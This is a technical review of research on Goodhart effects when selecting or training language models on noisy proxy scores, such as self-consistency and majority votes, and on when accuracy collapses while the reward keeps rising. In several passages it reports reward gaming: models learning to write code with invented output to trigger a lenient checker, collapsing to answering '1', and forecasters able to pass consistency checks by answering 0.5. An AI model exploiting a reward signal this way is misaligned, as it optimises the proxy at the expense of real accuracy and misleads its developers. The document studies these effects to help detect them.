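Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested such corrections on models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. The score was accuracy on labelled questions rather than consistency, but the selection problem is the same. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the round's average was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage. The mean measured advantage was 5.0 percentage points from the real mean before correction, and shrinking the measured advantages brought it within 0.6 points. But over whole runs, none of the stricter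 acceptance rules they tried, including a Bayesian one, beat adopting whichever version scored higher.

Their runs also show how ordinary noise can do harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. The gains in the table above are relative to the average candidate, but a developer who already has a good model needs to beat that model. Suppose the average new version is one standard deviation less accurate than the current model. At ρ = 0.49, the highest-scoring of four candidates gains 0.50 standard deviations, so it is still half a standard deviation worse than the current model, even though its score may well be higher. Hu and Tang prove that in the extreme case, where all candidates are equally harmful and each round uses fresh questions, performance declines steadily while every adopted change appears to be a gain.

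### Why the tail of the error matters

Under hard selection, the outcome depends on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount. Among normally distributed errors of at least 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1% reach 5. If the probability of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, a power law, about half do. An extreme score therefore most likely comes from fairly high accuracy combined with a fairly large upward error when errors are normal, but from one enormous error when they follow a power law, in which case the score is almost no evidence of accuracy.

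*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes selection on a metric M = G + ξ, where the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal G. Only the top fraction α of candidates by M is kept, and α approaches zero. If G and ξ are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates tends to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average G keeps rising. If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero at some point and the average G stops rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, meaning that further selection is useless but harmless.

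If G is uniform and ξ follows a power law, the average goal first rises and then falls back to where it started. On the way down, the correlation among the survivors is negative, which they call strong Goodhart. The reason is that a candidate with a low goal needs a larger error to pass a threshold m, and power-law errors that are large tend to overshoot in proportion to their size. For a density that falls as x^(−β) and a high enough threshold, the expected metric of a survivor with goal g is

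m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With m = 10 and β = 5, survivors with g = 0 score 13.3 on average and those with g = 1 score 13.0, so the worse candidates now have the higher average score.

In the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against keeping a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1). For ρ = 0.9 that is roughly the top half, and for ρ = 0.99 the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. At ρ = 0.62 the expression exceeds 1, which would rule out any selection, but they derived it for much smaller discrepancies.

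*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general theorems about selection above a threshold t, again assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

- Selection gains nothing in the limit if the goal has a finite mean, the error is subexponential, and the goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost certainly responsible for it.
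- The average goal grows without limit if the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has a finite mean and no upper bound.

They call the first outcome catastrophic, although it only returns the average goal to its level before selection. Because the noise ξ is independent of the goal, a candidate with goal g passes with probability P(ξ ≥ t − g), which never decreases as g increases, so the survivors cannot be worse on average than a random draw. Strong Goodhart, as defined in 2024, therefore means a lower average goal than milder selection would give.

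Accuracy has an upper bound, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers bounded goals. If the error is independent of the goal, best-of-n selection approaches the maximum when the errors are normal, levels off below it when their tails are exponential, and returns to the average when their tails are heavier.

### Errors that depend on accuracy

Independence is hard to defend for consistency scores, because wrong answers can have very low agreement when the model guesses or very high agreement when it repeats a misconception, while the agreement of right answers may vary less.

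Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this situation. Let the scores of right answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, selection helps at first and then fails. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

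n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1, this happens at about 7 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Both distributions are normal, so light tails do not prevent this when the spread depends on whether a candidate is right.

Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a goal with many levels. If the errors are normal and their spread is largest at one level of the goal, selection chooses candidates at that level as it becomes ever harder. If the least accurate candidates have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually performs worse than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors don't favour bad candidates. The goal is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates within one standard deviation of the average and is zero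 for all others. A score of 6 then requires either a one-in-a-billion candidate or a mediocre one with an error of at least 2.5 standard deviations, and the second is far more common. The gain from selection therefore tends to zero, whereas it would grow without limit if every candidate's error had a standard deviation of 2.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop independence. When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

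m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The goal keeps rising as long as a + c is positive, which is guaranteed when the goal has more variance than the discrepancy. They call this benign Goodhart because the goal still increases while the correlation among the survivors vanishes. (If a + c is negative, so is ρ, as in the negation example.) They also construct a case where the goal is exponential and the discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal down to its minimum of zero, and a lighter tail makes it fall faster. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that a lighter tail is not always safer when the discrepancy depends on the goal.

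The 2024 paper chooses among the names based on the correlation among the survivors, while the 2025 paper uses the same names but chooses mainly based on the goal's final value.

| Goal and discrepancy | Average goal as selection tightens | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential discrepancy, independent | Rises to a plateau | Weak | Weak |
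| Uniform goal, power-law discrepancy, independent | Rises, then returns to the original average | Strong | Weak |
| Discrepancy with the heaviest tail where the goal is lowest | Can fall to the lowest possible value | Infinite, if the goal has no lower bound | Strong |

Evidence on which case applies in practice comes mostly from reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is. Yano and colleagues found that right answers had higher average scores, while wrong answers often had more variable scores. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per question. In six combinations, all involving one set of programming problems, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32.

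Consistency scores could behave better or worse than this, and a developer can find out without knowing the error distribution. Let Q(u) be the average accuracy of candidates at quantile u of the score. Gui and colleagues use the identity

expected accuracy of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u from 0 to 1.

If Q never falls, accuracy never falls as n grows. For n = 100, half of the winners come from the top 0.7% of scores. A random sample of 320 labelled answers contains about two from that range, so the developer has to label extra answers there.

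### Ties at a perfect score

Agreement cannot exceed 1, and a violation cannot fall below zero. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a bound offers little protection when a developer simply picks the candidate with the highest score. The identity above involves only ranks, so squeezing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order leads to the same choice. Capping the score does change the choice, because it creates ties that the developer must break at random or by some other measure.

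Ties at the top are common. Mancoridis and Hitzig scored models on twelve types of consistency test, and on nine of them the lower and upper quartiles were identical. On one of these nine, the scores had a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.70, which fits a score that is either 1 or −1, with about 86% of cases at 1. Averaging all twelve types spread the scores out, with an interquartile range of 0.28.

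Once many candidates are perfect, the score works like a pass mark. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets up this case. Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, a right candidate passes with probability τ, and a wrong one with probability f. The overall pass rate is s = τp + f(1 − p). If the developer picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N independent candidates is

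(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, while the first does not change. With p = 0.4, τ = 1 and f = 0.3, the success rate is 40% for one candidate and 67% for four, and it never exceeds 69%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds a similar limit for computer programs checked by imperfect tests, and argues that it applies in any field where some wrong answers pass.

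The ceiling is lowest on hard questions, where help is most needed. With p = 0.02 and the same τ and f, only 6% of passing answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for problems on which a model keeps failing. The more attempts the model needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is to be false. A developer who generates answers until one is perfectly consistent should therefore record how many attempts it took.

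In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 answered 77 questions five times each. It gave the same answer all five times on 75 of them, including the only two questions its majority answer got wrong. Keeping only the unanimous answers would therefore retain both errors and discard two correct majority answers.

A developer can separate tied candidates by adding harder checks or averaging over more kinds of check. More samples can distinguish an answer that a model gives 90% of the time from one it gives 99% of the time, but they cannot reveal an error that the model always makes. The developer also needs to validate the finer ranking, because the difference between violations of 0.0001 and 0.0002 is useful only if violations still correlate with accuracy among nearly perfect models.

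### Whether regressional effects count as Goodhart effects

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an essay on Garrabrant's original four categories, objects that none of the ordinary shortfall belongs under Goodhart's law, because the measure has not become any worse. In the basketball example, if seven-foot players are better on average than players of six foot three, height is as good a guide at the top as it was before. The essay suggests reserving the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable.

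Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant already accepted or addressed much of this, and that it had made the link to "tails come apart" clearer. That phrase means that the candidates with the most extreme scores are usually not the ones with the most extreme values of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because no inexact metric can avoid it.

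In the normal model, the expected accuracy at score m is ρm however large m is, so one extra standard deviation of score adds as much expected accuracy at the top as in the middle. But the correlation collapses among the selected candidates. If ρ is 0.62 overall, it is only 0.24 within the top 1% by score, because their scores are nearly equal while the scatter in their accuracy has hardly shrunk. The essay concedes that correlations fall when the range narrows, but doubts that the taxonomy meant this. Such a collapse arguably fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

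The objection does not extend to heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected value for the goal, and a power-law error can make this false even when it is pure noise. For this reason, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, presents its heavy-tailed model as a study of the regressional case. A developer should lower the forecast when the shortfall is predictable, and select less hard when accuracy falls. When Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall while the proxy kept rising, they concluded that either the noise violated their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

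## Judging whether wrong majority labels cancel out in training

When a user picks answers by majority vote, a wrong majority spoils only one answer. Majority-vote training often rewards wrong majority answers, which also changes the model. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, only 34% of the majority answers in the first batch were correct. Yet after 20 steps, majority-vote rewards had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for gold rewards.

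Zuo and colleagues offer a partial explanation from their AIME experiment. At the start, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly got a reward of 0. But mostly correct rewards can still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 3 of 16 responses share a wrong answer and the other 13 are wrong in different ways. Then 13 of the 16 rewards are correct, but the update still pushes the model towards the shared wrong answer. Rewards based on the true answer would all be 0 and cause no update.

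It also doesn't explain how a model can become more accurate than its own majority votes. If training only taught a model to give its majority answer to each question, its accuracy could not exceed that of the majority answers. But on a set of competition problems, Zuo and colleagues raised a small model's single-answer accuracy more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy, so what the model learned from some questions must have carried over to others.

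### One question's share of an update

Wilson and colleagues argue that, because all questions share one set of parameters, a question's answers change mostly because of the other questions in the batch. On two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64 questions, it caused 0.83%.

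These percentages understate the influence because the measure behind them grows with the square of the change (in the reported data, a step ten times as long raises it about a hundredfold). In terms of the size of the shift, 0.38% corresponds to about 6% and 0.83% to about 9%, which are still small shares. On 76 questions with a wrong majority answer in the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, the majority-vote update nevertheless raised the expected gold reward, to a first approximation, in 82% of cases.

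### Comparing two updates on the same responses

To compare the rewards directly, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response. A reward affects an update only through the weight it gives each response, so they could use one set of responses to calculate the update that any reward would have produced. They used only questions with both right and wrong responses, since the gold reward produces no update on the others.

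They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates do not have a cosine of 1 if they come from different questions, because most of each question's gradient is specific to it. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions at random into halves A and B and calculated

Let
X = cos(majority update on A, gold update on B),
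Y = cos(gold update on A, gold update on B), and
Z = cos(majority update on A, majority update on B).

The ratio X/√(YZ) corrects for noise from the choice of questions. It estimates the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates in an unlimited batch. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 0.997.

| Model before training | Questions | Gold with gold (Y) | Majority with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
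|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The agreement is close on all five models, but a small angle barely lowers the cosine from 1. At the lower end of the interval, the angle could be as large as 9 degrees for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 23 degrees for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

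### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update of a batch into two parts:

G_majority = (1 − β) G_gold + E,

where E is perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold update that majority voting fails to deliver. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so it mostly costs time, whereas misdirection takes the model somewhere the gold reward would not. In the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, β was −0.055 (slightly more than the full gold update) and R was 0.43, which puts the two updates 22 degrees apart.

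Whether misdirection survives in larger batches depends on how vectors add up. Take B vectors with an average squared length of s², and let the average inner product of two different vectors be ρs². The square of their sum contains B products of a vector with itself and B(B − 1) products of different vectors, so

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the vectors partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their sum has length s√B. If ρ is positive, the vectors share a direction, and the sum's length grows in proportion to B once B is well above 1/ρ.

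Now let the gold gradients have size s_g and alignment ρ_g. A fraction ε of the questions have wrong labels, and their errors (the parts perpendicular to the gold update) have size s_e and alignment ρ_e. Dividing one sum by the other gives

R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

If errors are independent, ρ_e is zero and R falls towards zero as 1/√B, however many labels are wrong. When errors are shared, R levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g). The table shows R when 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02.

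| Questions in the batch | Independent errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Wilson and colleagues found almost no alignment among the errors of Qwen3-4B-Base. The average cosine between two questions' errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. For gold gradients, it was 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the rest. When they doubled the batch from 64 to 128 questions, the summed error grew by a factor of 1.44, close to √2, and the summed gold gradient grew by a factor of 1.76.

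A real batch is noisier than in these comparisons because it also includes questions on which every response is wrong. The gold reward provides no signal on those questions, but the majority vote still rewards a wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included them, misdirection in the first batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine was still 0.985 (0.940 to 1.073), so the additional errors seem to have no common direction either.

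Errors cancel across questions, but not across responses to the same question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling more responses per question removes only the wrong labels caused by a small sample. Labels that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong remain.

### Random flips and flips by a rule

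Random flips of the gold reward are the clearest case of independent errors. If each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its expected value is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε.

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so every advantage, and therefore the update, is multiplied by 1 − 2ε on average. At ε = 0.3 the factor is 0.4. For example, if ten of 16 responses are correct, their expected advantage falls from 0.375 to 0.15, and that of the other six goes from −0.625 to −0.25. The expected update keeps its direction, but the noise doesn't shrink with it, so matching the original signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly 1/0.4², or about six, times as many questions.

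*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor, written as the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, here 0.7 − 0.3. In its idealized model, verifier errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy as long as this difference is positive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that when all the rewards in a group flip together, the factor holds even if the training method divides by the group's standard deviation. In its experiments on Python problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within about 2 points of the clean baseline at a 30% flip rate, but much worse at 40% and above.

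A model can fail to train stably even when the expected update is in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a Qwen model still learned well with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Wilson and colleagues then kept the number of errors the same but flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, rather than flipping rewards at random. This favours short answers on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

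| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule-based update pointed slightly away from the gold update. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on the same responses, and its update had a cosine of 0.997 with the gold update. An off-the-shelf reward model, which gives higher scores to certain kinds of response on every question, had a cosine of 0.982, with an interval that excludes 1.

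Shared errors can also grow during training, because a model can learn to produce whatever earns the undeserved reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero, although few responses had contained the word at the start. Errors that follow a rule can therefore make training fail even if they are rare at first.

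### From one update to a training run

The match between the two updates holds for one model at one moment, but it persisted during training. At step 20, the corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B-Base was 1.000 (0.972 to 1.030). There was also direct evidence that improvement spreads between questions. Of 66 hard test problems with a wrong majority answer before training, 13 had a correct one by step 20. This is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, and none of these problems was deliberately included in training.

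Majority-vote training achieved nine tenths of gold training's gain in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of its gain in the accuracy of a 64-response vote, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to more reliably give answers it already favoured. Doubling the batch to 512 questions had not closed the gap in majority accuracy by step 10, so misdirection within single batches is probably not the cause.

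Part of the cause may be that errors add up across steps. Over nine steps, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk. If the average cosine stayed at 0.030, then by the formula for sums, the error would begin to grow in proportion to the number of steps at about 1/0.030, or 33 steps, which is longer than the whole 26-step run. Wilson and colleagues also had only two runs per reward, all with one model.

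The labels have to come from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues labelled the step-20 responses with the original model's majority answers, 33% of the labels were correct, almost as many as the current model's 35%. But the old labels produced only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current ones.

### Wrong labels on repeated questions

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how many wrong labels training can withstand. They labelled a random fraction of 2,048 questions with the model's most common wrong answer among 96 responses, and kept these labels fixed during training. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most of the seven pairings of model and subject did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. But Llama models deteriorated in those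 subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles.

A wrong label can leave some of a question's rewards correct, so the 50% threshold doesn't contradict the calculation for random flips. For example, if two of eight responses are right, two match the wrong label and four give other wrong answers, the label produces four wrong rewards and four right ones. If the updates from mislabelled questions averaged out to zero, 50% wrong labels would leave half of the gold update, as much as 25% random flips would. The Llama models should then have kept learning, so their errors probably did not average out.

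Repetition is one likely reason the wrong labels did not cancel out. Rahman and colleagues trained for 496 steps with 64 questions each, so every question came up about 15 times, and any wrong label was the same each time. Fifteen equal updates in the same direction add up to 15 times one update, whereas 15 in independent directions would add up to only about four times. Wilson and colleagues used fresh questions throughout, and they warn that errors may accumulate when training revisits the same ones. The Llama model's rewards in mathematics fit this explanation because they rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which means the model was learning the wrong labels themselves.

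The batches may also have been too small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common signal outweighs the question-specific part only in batches of more than about 66 questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 37 to 43 for two Qwen3 models. Rahman and colleagues trained the same Llama model with batches of 64.

But repetition and batch size can't be the full explanation. Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama base model more mathematical pretraining and then fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. The model then improved with 70% of labels wrong, under largely the same training schedule. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. A model that reaches right answers by unrelated routes may have little common signal to outweigh the errors, though neither group measured this.

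The Qwen models' tolerance of wrong labels may also be overstated. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong labels and found that 16.4% of them should not have counted as wrong. With those removed, wrong labels lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points at 100%. At 100%, the model still improved on its starting point, but no more than when it was rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. Some of the gains that remain under heavy corruption may therefore have nothing to do with the labels.

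The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns fresh questions with current labels and the other concerns repeated questions with fixed labels. They also show that a local match guarantees little about the outcome of long training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a corrected cosine of 0.997 before training, yet when Rahman and colleagues trained it at length on majority votes in mathematics, its accuracy fell while its reward rose.

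### A test for shared errors

A developer with a labelled sample can repeat the measurements of Wilson and colleagues for any score that assigns a reward to each response.

1. Draw several hundred labelled questions from the intended field, sample 16 responses to each from the current model, and keep the questions with both right and wrong responses.
2. Calculate each question's gradient under the score and under the gold reward. The difference is that question's error.
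3. Add up the errors over random sets of 32, 64 and 128 questions. Independent errors grow by a factor of about 1.4 with each doubling, while errors with a strong common direction approach a factor of 2.
4. Calculate the corrected cosine from random halves, with a confidence interval from resampling the questions.
5. Repeat the calculation with gold rewards flipped at random and flipped by length, at the score's own error rate. If the results do not differ clearly, the sample is too small.

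The score fails the test if its errors grow clearly faster than those of a random reward, or if the interval for the cosine lies below 1. With about 200 questions, the interval for the Llama models extended roughly 0.07 on either side, so a developer who wants to detect small deviations needs more questions. A pass applies only to the next few updates, so the developer should repeat the test on fresh questions during training. The developer should also compare errors from different steps, since these can align even when the errors within each batch do not.

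A developer without access to gradients can still check whether the score favours long responses, a certain format or a particular answer more than the gold reward does. One of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained on majority votes came to answer 0 to unrelated science questions, which counting the winning answers would reveal. This check finds only the patterns that someone thinks to look for.

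The test matters most for scores based on consistency violations, which Wilson and colleagues did not examine. A forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering 0.5 to everything. Rewarding forecasters for passing these checks could therefore pull every forecast towards 0.5, and increasing the batch size would not average out this bias. The conditional check does penalize answering 0.5 to everything.

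## Finding the point where more agreement stops meaning more accuracy

Majority-vote training can improve a model for hundreds of steps and then make it much worse, while agreement keeps rising. This later decline, known as collapse, is an extremal Goodhart effect, because training pushes agreement beyond the range in which it is a fair guide to accuracy. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, label errors largely cancelled out, but the training runs lasted only 26 steps, too few to reach collapse.

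### Sharpening on a single question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, begin with one question. They suppose that an update maximizes the majority-vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it stood before the update. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

A smaller β allows a larger step. Whether the majority answer is correct makes no difference.

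Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35 and other answers the rest of the time. If β = 1 and there are enough samples for the vote to pick the most probable answer, full updates have the following effect.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer (agreement) | Right answer (accuracy) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
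| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the right answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, accuracy would have risen to 0.93 instead.

A real update moves the probability only part of the way to p′, because training takes a single gradient step on each batch instead of solving the maximization. He and colleagues therefore claim only that the new probability lies between p and p′. A full update adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer. If each real update added a tenth of that, the model in the example would need 30 updates instead of three to reach the same probability.

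The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every update. The probability then converges to 1, so the model ends up giving only its initial majority answer. The total probability of the other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per full update, and more slowly with partial updates. The theorem also needs updates that do not become too small too soon, because a probability that rises at every step could still level off below 1.

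He et al. tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The reward was the model's own confidence in each response rather than a majority vote, but it also favours responses the model is already likely to give. After 100 passes over each problem, the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token had changed between right and wrong in only three of the 25 cases. Two became right and one became wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in an answer that was already right or already wrong. With so few problems, the true share of changes could be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

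### Close races between two answers

The assumption that the majority answer never changes is doubtful when two answers start out nearly tied. Each vote uses only a few samples, so the runner-up can win some early votes, and every win makes the next one more likely. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives a lock-in law for how often the model settles on the runner-up.

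In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable logit, which is the logarithm of its probability up to a constant. If the logits of the two leading answers start a distance ζ apart, the runner-up wins with probability

1 − Φ( ζ / (σ√η) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, η is the effective size of a training step and σ measures the noise in the votes. The formula is accurate for small steps and close races. Take the example above without the minor answers, so that the wrong answer starts at 0.53 and the right one at 0.47. The distance ζ is ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13, and σ is about 0.49 with eight samples per vote. With η = 0.1, the right answer would overtake the wrong one about 20% of the time. With η = 0.02, it would do so only about 3% of the time, because smaller steps average over more votes before the race is decided.

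In a real network the answers share parameters. An update that makes a minor answer less probable also drags down whichever leading answer has more in common with it. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover, and it changes the law to

1 − Φ( (ζ + B) / (σ√η) ),

where B is the total spillover, which they calculate from the model's gradients before training, and σ now includes the noise that spillover adds. If B is negative and larger than ζ, the runner-up is the favourite from the start. Spillover matters a great deal in practice. To fit the results without it, Hwang and colleagues had to pretend that the training steps were 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

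Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions per model with ten options each. They made their final predictions before training by simulating each run from gradients measured at the start. These predictions had Brier scores between 0.117 and 0.159, which was 0.057 to 0.084 better than a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes. The predicted probabilities were somewhat overconfident for two models and underconfident for the third. The researchers counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 0.95. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions.

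For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so the race between the top two answers can noticeably affect accuracy. However, every answer in the experiments was a single letter, and training included no KL penalty. The law may not hold for answers that follow long written reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that lock-in happens with free-form answers too. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got wrong by the end of majority-vote training. Early on, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. In the last third of training it almost never did. Some of this fall is due to selection, since Lin and colleagues counted only problems that the model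 ended up getting wrong. But the high starting figure means that the vote was initially correct on many of them, and problems that deteriorated rarely recovered.

### Rise and fall over whole runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued majority-vote training long enough to see both stages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, with 32 responses to each, and compared it with a copy that received gold rewards. They measured accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. The two models improved at about the same rate at first, and the majority-vote model peaked at roughly double its original accuracy.

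The second stage appeared in training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult competition problems. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with gold rewards, and then fell sharply. The copy trained with gold rewards kept improving. Just as accuracy began to fall, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by a few incoherent words.

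At 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover at most 9,600 problems, so the decline began before any problem was repeated, and repeated wrong labels cannot explain it. The training did include a KL penalty, but its coefficient, β = 0.001, was so small that the penalty set effectively no limit. In the formula of He and colleagues, that value would let a single full update multiply the odds of the majority answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

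Problem difficulty seems to affect collapse more than model size does. On the easier MATH training set of 12,000 problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse until the model had trained on the full set more than twice. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Majority-vote training matched or exceeded gold training early on, then accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. To rule out a poor choice of settings, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per problem. Nearly all settings eventually failed. Combining the most stable ones only postponed collapse to around step 1,000, after about four passes through the data. (Some rewards based on the model's confidence failed in other ways, through very short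 or repetitive responses.)

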